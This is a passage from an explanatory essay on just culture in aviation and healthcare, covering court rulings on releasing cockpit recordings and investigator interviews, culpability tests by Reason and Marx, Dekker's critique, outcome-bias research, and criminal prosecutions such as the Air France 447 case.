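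A coroner later asked for the film too, and the High Court refused in 2022. It confirmed that the protection covers all cockpit footage, including film a pilot makes by choice. It also accepted evidence that release might discourage pilots from fitting cameras, which the earlier judges had doubted. The two results are compatible, because a criminal investigation has a different purpose from the AAIB's, while the coroner wanted to re-examine something the AAIB had already studied. But the judges disagreed about how pilots would react, which shows how much the balancing test depends on untested predictions.

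### The Halifax recording

In March 2015 an Air Canada jet hit the ground short of the runway in a snowstorm at Halifax, Nova Scotia. Several people were injured, and passengers sued the airline, the pilots, the manufacturer Airbus, the airport and others. Airbus asked for the cockpit voice recording to help it defend itself and pursue claims against other defendants. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which had the only copy, objected, as did the airline and the pilots.

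A judge listened to the cockpit voice recording in private and ordered its release. The release was conditional and only to the parties, according to the law firm WeirFoulds' *Contents of Cockpit Voice Recorder Released in Class Action*. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll‑Byrne* (2022).

Under the Canadian statute, the recording stays private unless the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege. The majority held that the party seeking the recording must show that it may contain relevant and convincing evidence that is unavailable elsewhere. The judge then weighs this against the effects of release on pilots' privacy and on aviation safety, which depends on crews talking freely. The majority warned against releasing recordings just because they are more reliable than memory,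 since that is nearly always true and would make release routine. A court should first consider other ways to fill gaps in the evidence, such as using the Board's report to refresh the pilots' memories.

In this case the gaps in the pilots' evidence concerned the cause of the accident, and therefore who was liable. The majority held that the judge was entitled to find the recording necessary. The two dissenting judges agreed with much of the test but thought the judge had applied it wrongly. Among other things, they objected that he had given weight to the case being a class action and had ordered release to make the evidence complete. They would have sent the request to a different judge.

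The Board also lost on procedure. It had wanted to explain the recording to the judge without the other parties present, but the majority held that it had no right to do so. A judge who needs the help may allow it, but otherwise the Board could have to either leave out its best argument or reveal part of what it was trying to protect.

### One accident and three requests

Suppose an airliner lands too fast on a wet runway and runs off the end, killing a passenger. The first officer tells police that he twice urged the captain to abandon the landing. The captain denies hearing him. Police suspect gross negligence and ask the safety investigators for the captain's statement, the cockpit voice recording and the raw flight data.

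The captain's statement is protected because the investigators hold it. Police can interview the captain themselves, but the captain may refuse to answer. The statement may then be the only evidence of what the captain was thinking, so the request might pass the fourth step. It would probably still fail at the fifth, especially in England. The captain may have had to answer the investigators, has not consented to the statement's release, and would be harmed by it. Release would also show other pilots that what they tell investigators can help to convict them.

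The recording is protected wherever it is, but police have a better case for obtaining it. The only two people who know what was said disagree, and the recording could settle the matter. If it also indicates gross negligence, that favours release. A court could limit release to police, prosecutors and the defence. In England the result is uncertain, because in 2016 the High Court distinguished Hill's private film from recordings that the law requires. A Scottish judge ordered the release of such recordings in 2015, but said the decision set no precedent. If the captain admitted hearing the warnings, police would no longer need the recording to prove they were given.

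Under Annex 13, police do not need to pass the balancing test to get the flight data. They can work out the aircraft's speed and braking from it, but they will need their own expert, because the AAIB's analysis is protected. In an EU country, police could get the data only through secure procedures or after a decision that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm.

The three records depend to different degrees on people's willingness to cooperate. A captain can leave things out or refuse to talk. Crew members cannot easily avoid speaking on a flight deck, but they can choose their words, and some may be able to erase a recording afterwards. Pilots have much less control over the flight data, and airlines need it for maintenance, so releasing it is less likely to deprive future investigators of information.

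### When a protected statement leads to other evidence

Suppose the captain also tells investigators that he was exhausted and had texted a friend about it the night before. The investigators keep the interview private, but their report discusses fatigue. Police read the report, obtain the captain's phone records and find the message. The prosecutor never sees the interview but can now prove that the captain knew he was unfit to fly.

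Paragraph 5.12 restricts the disclosure and use of the interview, but does not expressly ban evidence that police find because of it, which lawyers call derivative evidence. A leak or an urgent safety warning could also lead police to such evidence. The conditions on the Shoreham film covered experts' analysis of it, but would not obviously have covered a new witness whom police found through the film.

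Some laws also limit the use of evidence derived from protected material. An example in ICAO's manual bars, in most criminal proceedings against crew members, anything obtained "as a direct or indirect result" of using an on-board recording, but it does not cover interviews. The FAA's promise not to use reports made to NASA also covers information derived from them, but it applies only to the FAA's own enforcement actions.

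If such a ban covered all interviews, a reckless pilot could tell investigators everything and then argue that any later evidence came from the interview. Courts could instead admit evidence that prosecutors can show they obtained independently, as American courts do when witnesses are compelled to testify under immunity. Police could prepare by recording what they knew, and when, before the safety report came out. This rule protects a witness better than paragraph 5.12 does, but it may exclude sound evidence whose origin police cannot prove.

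### The case for disclosure

Keeping statements and recordings out of court can harm an innocent defendant as well as help a guilty one. If prosecutors charged the first officer in the example, he might need the recording to prove that he gave the warnings. The Supreme Court of Canada recognized that excluding evidence on a central issue may make a trial unfair. That risk is a good reason to prefer a balancing test to an absolute ban. Under that test, a judge can examine the record privately and release only what the defence needs.

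Bereaved families may want to know more than the report tells them, or to check whether the investigators were right. ICAO says investigators should brief families throughout the investigation and tell them the conclusions before publishing the report. This keeps families informed but does not let them test the conclusions. But nobody can withdraw a recording of a dying crew once it is public, and the crew have families too. Giving bereaved families private access to recordings under strict conditions would respect both groups better than publication, although the Shoreham copies show that such conditions can fail.

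People who want a record may also have no other source for what it contains. The Canadian majority suggested refreshing a pilot's memory with the official report, but that is a poor substitute if the pilot comes to remember the report's version instead. The lack of another source strengthens the case for releasing the record, but it can also strengthen the case for protecting it. If only the captain knows why he continued the landing, safety investigators need a candid account from him as much as the police do.

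The strength of these arguments depends on whether disclosure makes people less willing to help investigators. ICAO's manual relies partly on a principle from a psychology textbook, that people tend not to repeat behaviour that has unpleasant results. This is plausible, but it does not show how often disclosure stops people from talking. In 2010, an Ontario appeal court found that the judge had been given no evidence that releasing a cockpit recording would have this effect.

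The AAIB gave the High Court more evidence when it opposed the coroner's request for the Shoreham film. Julian Firth, a principal inspector, said he knew of cases in which the disclosure of recordings had influenced crews who could alter them. Several experts had also told him, after an inquest revealed their role, that they would not help the AAIB again. The court found the evidence compelling. It is better than a general prediction because it describes actual behaviour, but it came from the agency resisting disclosure and included no figures.

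It also concerned recordings and outside experts more than pilots' interviews. English courts have hardly ever considered releasing interviews, so there is little experience of what would happen if they released them. There is much more experience with published reports. Litigants were routinely using the AAIB's reports while the AAIB received a high degree of cooperation and seldom needed its power to compel answers. This suggests that admitting reports in civil suits does little harm, so the case for excluding them is weaker than the case for protecting interviews.

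## Deciding which conduct loses protection

Most of the protections described so far have an exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Employers decide which acts it covers by using culpability tests, which are sets of questions about what a person did, knew and intended. Different tests give different results when someone knowingly skips a step because everyone around them skips it, though their results match for sabotage and for simple slips.

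Sidney Dekker, a critic of prosecuting professionals, argues that who applies the rules matters more than where they draw the line between protected and unprotected conduct. Research gives him some support, since people working from the same definitions often classify the same act differently, and they judge it more harshly if someone died. But this does not mean that all judgements are equally good.

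### Reason's decision tree

Many later tests adapt a decision tree that James Reason published in 1997. The Global Aviation Information Network's guide reproduces the tree, which is for acts that contributed to an accident or serious incident. The user works through it separately for each unsafe act.

1. Did the person intend both the action and its consequences? If so, the act may be sabotage, and the police will probably deal with it.
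2. Had the person taken an unauthorized substance? If so, was there a medical reason? Taking a drug for an illness is less blameworthy than taking it for pleasure.
3. Did the person knowingly break safe operating procedures? If so, were those procedures available, workable, intelligible and correct? If they were, the result is a "possible reckless violation". If they were not, the system induced the violation.
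4. Could a comparable colleague have made the same error? If not, was the person badly trained, badly selected or inexperienced? If so, the system induced the error. Otherwise it is a "possible negligent error".
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? An error that gets this far is blameless either way, but someone with a history may need training or counselling.

The results are listed from most to least culpable. Two of them include the word "possible", so the tree is used to identify cases for closer examination, not to establish guilt. Reason was sure only that the extremes, malicious damage and recreational drug use, were unacceptable. In a foreword to the guide, he wrote that there would always be a grey area to settle case by case. He added that aviation organizations using such methods seemed to judge only about 10% of the contributing acts culpable. He gave no data for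 this figure, but if it is roughly right, staff can report most of their unsafe acts without fear of punishment.

### The substitution test

The fourth question is the substitution test, which many organizations also use by itself. The user imagines what a colleague with similar experience would have done in the same situation, or asks real colleagues.

The outcome of the substitution test, which compares a person's conduct with what peers would have done, can depend on its wording. In the Global Aviation Information Network's version, peers consider how events looked at the time and say whether they would have behaved any differently. *Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, Cromie's slides from Trinity College Dublin, reproduces a version for aircraft maintenance in which peers consider whether they could possibly have made the same or a similar error. In the journal American Nurse,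 the question is whether three other clinicians with similar experience would be likely to make the same error. Almost anyone could possibly leave a tool inside an engine, but few people are likely to do so on a given night, so the same slip can pass the maintenance version and fail the nursing one.

The test's main advantage is that it makes whoever applies it consider the situation as the person saw it, before the outcome was known. Its main weakness is that it compares people with their colleagues, who may all have the same bad habit. *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety*, an ethnographic study of several hospital sites, draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens to argue that workplace norms influence what members consider proper conduct far more than outside codes do. If so, colleagues asked to judge a case will tend to excuse whatever is normal where they work.

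Reason and his colleague Alan Hobbs added a "foresight test" in 2001. Before considering the error, the user asks whether the person knowingly did something that an average worker would recognize as making a serious error more likely. Examples include clowning around, using equipment known to be substandard, and becoming exhausted by working a double shift. If so, the error may be culpable even though the person made it innocently. The user should still apply the substitution test, because there may have been a good reason for the double shift.

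### Marx's categories

The American safety consultant David Marx focuses on what the person knew about the risk. In 2001 he distinguished human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional violations. His later scheme, which many hospitals use, has three categories. The definitions below follow *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture* (Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues, 2026).

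| Category | What the person did | Usual response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human error | Made an unintended mistake | Console the person and improve the system |
| At-risk behaviour | Left out an expected safeguard, often because the risk seemed small or the omission had become normal | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
| Reckless behaviour | Consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Consider discipline |

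Marx contrasted this approach with two other disciplinary policies. Under an outcome-based policy, the punishment depends on how much harm resulted, although nobody fully controls that. Under a rule-based policy, it depends on whether the person broke a rule, although some rules do not fit the circumstances.

One argument against punishing people who did not see the risk is that the threat of punishment cannot deter them. The Global Aviation Information Network quotes two legal scholars, Robinson and Grall, who made this argument in 1983. It also quotes the American Law Institute, which drafted a model criminal code in 1962 and took the opposite view, that people who know they can be punished for carelessness have an extra motive to pay attention. Each argument probably fits some errors better than others. The threat of punishment might make a pharmacist read a label twice, but it is unlikely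 to stop someone from misreading it.

### A skipped leak check

The tests give different answers in the following invented case. At four in the morning, an engineer changes the oil filter on an airliner's engine. She fits a seal slightly out of place and does not notice. The manual requires her to run the engine afterwards and check for leaks. To do that, she would have to have the aircraft towed to a remote stand, which takes an hour, and it is due to leave at six. Most engineers on the night shift skip the check, and nobody can remember a leak. She skips it too. On the next flight the engine loses its oil, and the crew shut it down and land safely.

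| Test | The misplaced seal | The skipped check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason's tree | Blameless error | Possible reckless violation, if the procedure was workable |
| Substitution test alone | No blame | No blame, because most of the shift would have done the same |
| Marx's categories | Human error: console her | At-risk behaviour: coach her, unless she knew the risk was serious |

All three excuse the misplaced seal, provided her colleagues admit that they might have made the same mistake, but each treats the skipped check differently.

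In Reason's tree, someone who knowingly breaks a procedure never reaches the substitution test. The manager asks instead whether the procedure was workable, and an hour's tow is inconvenient but possible. In explaining the same step, the Global Aviation Information Network also asks whether the system encouraged the violation and whether it had become part of local working practice. The answers to those questions would help to excuse her. Two managers could therefore use the same tree and reach opposite results.

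Under Marx's categories, the result depends on what she believed. She needs coaching if she thought a leak was almost impossible, but she was reckless if she knew it was a real danger and wanted to go home. Only she knows which is true, and she has a reason to claim she thought it was safe.

Coaching seems the best of the three responses. Punishing her would teach the rest of the shift to hide a shortcut they all take, and excusing her would leave the shortcut in use. But coaching her alone is not enough if her supervisors knew about it. Patrick Hudson, a Dutch psychologist, developed a version of the tree for Shell in 2004 that handles this better. Under his version, when a violation has become routine, the company should coach people at every level who condoned it and check whether the rule is necessary at all.

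### What gross negligence means

Prosecutors do not have to use any of these tests. They apply the law, and the usual legal threshold is gross negligence, which countries define differently.

The Global Aviation Information Network defines ordinary negligence as failing to recognize a risk that one should have recognized. It treats gross negligence as another name for recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Other definitions do not require awareness of the risk. In English law, a jury can convict someone of gross negligence manslaughter without proof of that awareness if the conduct was bad enough. The legal writers Eng and Schweikart, quoted in Elite Learning's *National Nursing Ebook Continuing Education*, describe gross negligence in American law as a heightened level of negligence that "may include recklessness", which implies that negligence can be gross without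 being reckless.

The EU's reporting regulation uses the phrase "disregard of an obvious risk", which could mean that the person noticed the risk or only that they should have. People can hardly disregard a risk they never noticed, but a judge may take "obvious" to mean obvious to any competent engineer.

If the engineer in the example never thought about a leak, she would keep her protection under the narrow definition but might lose it under the broad one. An airline that promises not to discipline staff who were unaware of a risk cannot guarantee that a prosecutor will use the same definition.

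### Dekker's argument

Reason wanted the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour to be "clearly drawn and understood", as he put it in *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998). Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, objected that a clear line is not enough. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No act is culpable in itself. People judge it culpable afterwards, when they interpret what happened.
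2. The terms in the tests, such as "negligence" and "violation", cannot settle the matter, because applying them requires further judgements.
3. People can describe the same event in several reasonable ways, and each description suggests a different remedy.
4. Therefore the central question is not where to draw the line but who has the power to draw it.

Dekker supports the second premise by analysing a standard definition of negligence, which refers to conduct below the normal standard and to what a prudent and reasonably skilful person would do. Applying this definition requires someone to decide what is normal, how far below it is too far, and what counts as prudent. Calling an action a "violation" also presupposes that the rule was right and the worker was wrong, although people often have to adapt written procedures to get their work done.

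His main example for the third premise is a British heart and chest surgeon who moved to New Zealand. Three of his patients died during or just after surgery. A professional college had found serious deficiencies in his work and judged that he had managed seven cases incompetently. Its report reached the police, and prosecutors charged him with manslaughter.

Dekker points out that one could also see the deaths as a failure to help foreign doctors adapt to local practice, to control who enters the profession, or to check surgeons' skills regularly, as airlines do with pilots. The surgeon testified that he had no regular junior staff and had to operate with medical students, which suggests a problem with the hospital. Or one could ask why hospitals outside the capital got so few resources and so little oversight. Treating the deaths as a crime leads to punishment, while the other descriptions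 lead to changes in training, staffing or funding.

Dekker objects to letting courts alone decide which conduct loses protection. A European directive of 2003 told states not to prosecute people for what they reported, except in cases of gross negligence, but each state's own courts decide what gross negligence is. He doubts that a court necessarily gets closer to the truth about someone's work than other institutions do. He also argues that criminal proceedings cut off information. In 1999 a pipeline explosion near Bellingham, Washington, killed three people, and federal prosecutors opened an investigation alongside the NTSB's. Several employees then used their constitutional right to silence with the NTSB as well as the police. After a fatal crash in New Zealand in 1995, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recording, and pilots soon began disabling their recorders.

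### Whether the argument works

Some judgements are better than others, even where judgement is unavoidable. Someone who has read the engine manual, watched a night shift and timed the tow is in a better position to judge the engineer than someone who has not. Dekker accepts part of this, writing that such judgements are possible and that he objects to guidance written as if they were unnecessary. Reason had acknowledged in 2004 that organizations must negotiate where the line goes, so the two men's views were closer than Dekker's criticism suggests.

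In places Dekker goes further and doubts that a court can see human performance any more clearly than other social institutions can. Yet he also recommends prosecutors with a background in aviation, because outsiders would "overlook or misjudge" subtle features of a professional's work. Outsiders can misjudge that work only if judgments about it can be right or wrong, so his advice depends on the more moderate view that some people judge such work more accurately than others.

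He could reply that judges should be assessed by how their decisions affect safety, not by whether the decisions are correct. He would then need evidence that decisions by peers or specialists make work safer, and the evidence on how punishment affects reporting is limited. A better reply is that people in different positions disagree in predictable ways. If so, the choice of judge will affect the verdict even when one verdict is better than another.

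The surgeon's case also proves less than Dekker wants. The hospital may have given him too little help, and he may also have been grossly incompetent. The authorities could have fixed the hospital's staffing and still prosecuted him. His own profession, not a court, first judged that he had handled seven cases incompetently. Its report then helped bring about the prosecution, so giving the decision to peers did not keep the case from the police.

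Courts regularly apply vague standards, such as whether a driver, doctor or builder took reasonable care. Several safeguards help keep their decisions from being arbitrary. The prosecution has to prove its case, both sides can call experts, judges give reasons, earlier cases guide later ones, and the loser may be able to appeal. A disciplinary meeting at an airline may have none of these safeguards.

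Dekker has two good answers to the argument that courts have experience with vague standards. First, legal safeguards do not guarantee that the judge understands the work. The Shoreham coroner, for example, decided that she needed no expert evidence on professional standards before judging how badly the pilot had flown. Second, a standard that lawyers can apply may still be unpredictable for an engineer deciding whether to report a mistake. The engineer will act on what she thinks a court might do, and an appeal years later comes too late to affect that decision. The law's experience with vague standards is a good reason to trust courts with the final decision in serious cases, but not to make them the first to judge every mistake.

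### How consistently people apply the tests

Lorenzo and colleagues showed short videos of unsafe care to 449 people in Spain, including doctors, nurses, managers, journalists and members of patient associations. Participants in each session watched two of the seven videos. They read definitions of honest error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour, then classified each act individually before any discussion.

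Respondents' answers matched the researchers' classification 48.4% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from guessing among three categories. Agreement was highest, at 67.4%, for acts the researchers considered reckless, and lowest, at 46%, for at-risk behaviour. The researchers had deliberately chosen acts near the boundaries, and their classification was only a consensus they reached among themselves after a pilot study. The result therefore probably understates how well people would agree on ordinary cases, but managers need a test for the borderline ones.

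Participants' written reasons partly explain the disagreement. They tended to choose honest error when they thought about workload, fatigue and stress, and at-risk behaviour when they noticed that someone had skipped an available check. In a nursing home scenario, 55.9% classed preparing a medicine incorrectly as an honest error, while 72.9% classed giving it to the wrong resident as at-risk behaviour. Some participants also used "reckless" to mean unprofessional, for example when someone refused to help a colleague, which does not match the definition.

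Cromie asked staff at one company in aircraft maintenance to choose a punishment for people in invented cases. In one, a junior technician used an unapproved tool and damaged a part, which cost the company $200,000. Further details made his conduct more understandable. The company kept only one of the correct tools, another unit was using it, and he had often seen senior colleagues use the wrong one. Cromie concluded that staff reasoned in line with just culture but started from different levels of punishment. Staff in North America were more punitive than those in Europe, newer employees more than long-serving ones, and operational staff more than managers.

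The two studies suggest that definitions and decision trees guide people's reasoning but do not by themselves lead them to the same verdict. These tools are probably most useful for making the person judging ask about training, workload and local practice before deciding. The Cleveland Clinic's *Nurse Leaders Have Meaningful Role in Ensuring a Just Culture* describes a six-question tree for managers and credits it with creating consistency. The tree may do so if managers also compare their decisions, but the questions alone are unlikely to.

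### How a bad outcome changes the verdict

Under both Reason's tree and Marx's categories, the amount of harm that followed should not affect how conduct is judged. The engineer's decision to skip the check would have been the same if the oil leak had caused a crash. In practice, health care organizations most often base their response on the harm, according to *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (2022), an article for nurses.

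Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, tested whether a worse outcome changes people's judgement. They gave 212 people descriptions of three hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation, and varied only whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. Participants rated how responsible the staff were from 1 to 5 and chose from a list of recommendations, some of them punitive.

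The average rating rose from 2.99 when there was little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. The share of people who chose a punitive recommendation also rose:

| Group | Little or no harm | Death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public (100 people) | 25.0% | 34.0% |
| Health care staff (71) | 12.7% | 25.4% |
| Patient safety experts (41) | 14.6% | 24.4% |

The experts also showed the effect, although the change among them amounts to only four people. The researchers also scored how far each person's recommendations targeted the system instead of individuals. The scores differed little between outcomes, and the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers recruited participants through social media. The effect could be larger in a real investigation, because people reading a questionnaire do not face a grieving family.

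Ratings differed more between groups than between outcomes. Members of the public rated staff responsibility at 3.67 on average, compared with 2.82 for experts with a clinical background and 2.66 for other experts. People who had been harmed in an incident, or whose close relative had, gave ratings about half a point higher than people who had not. These differences are the best support for Dekker's claim that it matters who decides, but they do not show which group was right. Experts may understand better how errors happen, or they may have become too ready to excuse them.

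An employer could reduce the effect of the outcome by having someone judge the conduct before learning what happened next. In the engineer's case, a panel could receive an account that ends when she signs off the job. Lea and colleagues suggest that researchers test such blinding. Blinding would be hard after a well-known accident, but easy for the near misses that make up most reports.

### Repeated violations and hand washing

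Some doctors objected instead that hospitals had become too reluctant to blame anyone. In *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety*, Wachter and Pronovost (2009) argued for penalties when staff repeatedly ignore a reasonable safety rule, using hand washing as their main example.

Robert Wachter wrote in *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (The Health Care Blog, 2009) that staff at most hospitals cleaned their hands only 30% to 70% of the times they should have, despite dispensers every few feet. He said his own hospital would suspend him for failing to sign patients' discharge records but would do nothing if he went five years without washing his hands. He and Pronovost concluded that "no blame" is a tool for making care safer, not a moral principle, and that it is the wrong tool for some well-established practices.

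*Medical Error and Individual Accountability* (Neerukonda, 2011) argues against punishing people who lacked training. It says hospitals should first try education and counselling, and then use penalties such as suspending a doctor's privileges for a week or two. It also says doctors, nurses and technicians should face the same consequences.

The culpability tests conflict on hand washing, as they do on the leak check. A doctor who skips it is knowingly breaking a workable rule, but many comparable colleagues do the same. Under Marx's scheme, the first response would usually be coaching. Wachter and Pronovost in effect asked what to do when coaching has failed.

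Dekker and Hugh (2010) replied in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They cited a two-year study of a large facility by Dekker and another colleague. They reported, without giving figures, that penalties had led people to hide unwanted behaviour but had not deterred it, and that intervention by peers had worked better. They also asked who would draw the line and who would report violations, and pointed to uncertainty about exactly when and how staff should wash their hands.

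Harry Peled, a Californian doctor, raised another objection. Safety campaigners had urged intensive care units to keep patients' blood sugar within a narrow range and told doctors who disagreed that they were behind the evidence. A large trial then found that the practice caused extra deaths. By punishing those doctors, hospitals would have been enforcing a harmful rule.

Wachter and Pronovost argued that penalties should apply only to practices that are easy to follow, have strong and lasting evidence behind them, and have not improved by other means. Hand washing met these criteria, but blood sugar targets did not. They admitted that colleagues avoid informing on one another when penalties could follow, and suggested video surveillance and unannounced checks.

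Wachter and Pronovost's narrower proposal avoids much of the objection about reporting, because a hospital can observe whether doctors wash their hands and does not depend on them to report it. But neither side had good evidence that its approach would work in hospitals. Wachter said neither he nor Pronovost had found a hospital that enforced meaningful penalties for habitual violations, so they had no results to offer.

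### Who should judge

EU law does not specify who decides individual cases under an aviation employer's just culture rules. In the master's thesis *Managing a Pragmatic Just Culture Implementation*, Pont (2019) reports that the decision often falls to the accountable manager, the executive responsible for the safety of an airline's operations. Two of the specialists Pont interviewed thought that companies should not make this decision at all, because only a judge can decide whether conduct is criminal. Pont replied that courts could not handle every minor incident, and that people learn best close to where the work is done.

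Each possible judge has different strengths.

| Judge | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line manager | Knows the work and can act quickly | May have tolerated or caused the shortcut |
| Peer panel | Knows what colleagues would have done | May share the same habits |
| Regulator | Has technical knowledge and can compare employers | May have approved the procedure or overlooked the problem |
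| Specialist prosecutor | Combines legal power with knowledge of the industry | Decides only whether to bring charges, and may depend on a few individuals |
| Court | Is independent, gives reasons and allows appeals | Is slow, may not understand the work, and may silence witnesses |

Dekker also describes countries where a judge of instruction reviews a prosecutor's case before it can go ahead, and can also consider the industry's interests. Other countries he describes place the prosecutor inside the aviation regulator. This brings expertise, but a regulator that failed to supervise an airline properly might prefer to see a pilot take the blame.

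Professional disciplinary boards have a similar conflict of interest. Dekker warns that they may sacrifice individuals to keep outsiders away from the profession. Wachter and Pronovost used the same motive to argue for penalties, saying that regulators and legislators would have less reason to intervene if doctors disciplined their colleagues. A profession that punishes people to protect its independence may choose those whose cases attract the most attention rather than those who took the worst risks.

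No single judge can settle every part of a case. For the engineer, the airline's safety department could establish the facts, and engineers from another base, who are less likely to share her shift's habits, could say what they would have done. Someone outside her chain of command could then decide on any sanction, which she could appeal. Dekker makes some similar suggestions, including a safety department separate from line management and a role for peers. He also advises organizations to talk to prosecutors in advance about how to get expert help, since an internal panel cannot prevent a criminal case.

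A peer panel would not necessarily be lenient. At the company Cromie studied, operational staff favoured more punishment than managers did. Safety experts are more likely to be lenient, judging by the ratings Lea and colleagues collected. People who have suffered harm may not accept the experts' verdict, which is a reason to publish how a panel reached its decisions, with names removed. People outside the profession could then check whether the panel ever finds anyone culpable.

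## When prosecutors bring charges

Prosecutors can bring charges regardless of what an employer or peer panel has decided. Since 2001, European prosecutors have won convictions against air traffic controllers, administrators, two airlines and an aircraft manufacturer over accidents and near misses. The arguments for prosecuting a company that had months to think about a known risk are stronger than those for prosecuting a controller who made a mistake in seconds. There is little evidence that either kind of prosecution has made flying safer.

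| Event | Accused | Charge | Main rulings | Time from event to last ruling listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linate runway collision, Milan, 2001 | A controller and three administrators | Manslaughter | Long prison sentences in 2004, some acquittals on appeal in 2006, final ruling in 2008 | More than 6 years |
| Air France 447, Atlantic, 2009 | Airbus and Air France | Involuntary manslaughter | Acquittal in 2023, conviction in 2026, further appeal | Almost 17 years |
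| Swiss air traffic incidents, 2011 and 2012 | Individual controllers | Endangering public traffic | Convictions in 2018 and 2019 | Between 6 and 8 years |
| Air Algérie 5017, Mali, 2014 | The Spanish airline Swiftair | Involuntary manslaughter | Conviction in 2026 | 12 years |

### The loss of Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered the flight recorders 23 months later, and French safety investigators used them to reconstruct what had happened.

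Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the external sensors that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot switched itself off and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, which left the two copilots alone in the cockpit, and the one at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside its safe flying limits. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The false speed readings lasted only about a minute, but the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled and never tried to recover.

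The investigators also asked why qualified pilots had reacted this way. Neither copilot had any high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The cockpit displayed no clear message that the computers had detected inconsistent speeds. The stall warning was confusing because it stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, however badly the aircraft was stalled. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace this type of probe, and mechanics finished replacing the probes on the first aircraft two days before the crash.

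### One set of facts and two verdicts

The criminal case took years. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, but families and pilots' unions challenged the dismissal, and a higher court ordered a trial in 2021 (Cour d'appel de Paris [Paris Court of Appeal], 2026).

The trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (Insurance Journal, 2023), a Reuters story, reports that the judge found four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France. For example, Airbus had not ordered the probes replaced before the accident and had not combined the airlines' reports to show the wider risk. But she held that a "probable causal link" between the negligence and the crash was not enough to prove a crime. The companies remained responsible under civil law. The prosecutors had also concluded, after nine weeks of evidence, that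 they could not establish criminal blame.

Prosecutors appealed anyway, to use the "full potential" of the appeals procedure, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). At the second trial, in autumn 2025, they asked for the maximum penalty. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies and fined each the legal maximum of €225,000. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. She called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*.

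Both courts found negligence, though not in all the same acts, but they disagreed over causation. An invented example shows why causation is difficult to prove. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 untrained crews crash when they lose their airspeed readings, compared with 10 of every 1,000 trained crews. Training then prevents 20 of every 30 crashes, which is ample reason for a safety investigator to recommend it. After a crash by an untrained crew, the chance that training would have saved that aircraft is about two in three. That would satisfy a civil court that asks what is more likely than not, but a criminal court that must be sure would have to acquit.

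The appeal court seems to have dealt with this problem through its wording. In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), its list of the faults it found, the judges describe each fault as having contributed indirectly but certainly to the situation that made the deaths possible. In the example, the lack of training certainly made a crash more likely, even though nobody can know whether training would have saved that flight. But the judges also held that a stall recovery procedure would have enabled the crew to react correctly. That is a confident claim, since the three pilots died and could not explain what they had understood. Crews who reported similar icing in 2008 and 2009 had evidently survived it, so such icing did not make a crash inevitable.

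The conviction is not final. Both companies announced that they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. Airbus objected in a press statement, *AF447 Flight* (2026), that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' own earlier submissions. Air France noted that courts had twice ruled out its criminal liability, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash* explains that the Court of Cassation considers only questions of law and can uphold the judgment, annul it or send the case back. A lawyer for the families thought a third full trial was possible.

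### What the trials added

Most of the faults that the appeal court found correspond to something the safety investigators had already published.

| Fault found by the court | What the safety investigators had reported |
| --- | --- |
| Airbus: no cockpit message in the first seconds to explain the failure | No message clearly indicated that the computers had detected inconsistent speeds |
| Airbus: no stall recovery procedure before the accident | Warning design and pilot training did not reliably produce the right response to a stall |
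| Airbus: rated the loss of airspeed readings "major" instead of "hazardous" | The assumptions about pilots' behaviour behind the "major" rating did not hold in this accident |
| Airbus: gave airlines information too late | Feedback from everyone involved had not revealed that crews were failing to apply the airspeed procedure |
| Air France: missing or unsuitable training | The copilots had no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the airspeed procedure |
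| Air France: poor handling of its crews' reports about icing in 2008 and 2009 | The same weakness in feedback |

Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), also from Reuters, describes a gulf between a safety report that focused mainly on the pilots and the wider chain of causes that the court highlighted. This is a fair description of the report's emphasis. Its sequence of events consists mostly of what the crew did and failed to do, and the companies' part appears only in the explanatory factors that follow. But the report did include those factors, so the court did not have to discover them.

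The trials added a judgement about responsibility, which safety investigators may not make, and made people answer in public for decisions taken years earlier. AeroXplorer's *After 17 years and two trials a Paris court has finally found* reports that an Air France representative admitted the airline could have provided high-altitude training but had sincerely believed it was unnecessary. A safety report can record that the training was missing, but the admission also shows that the airline had the means to provide it, which matters a good deal to whether the omission was negligent.

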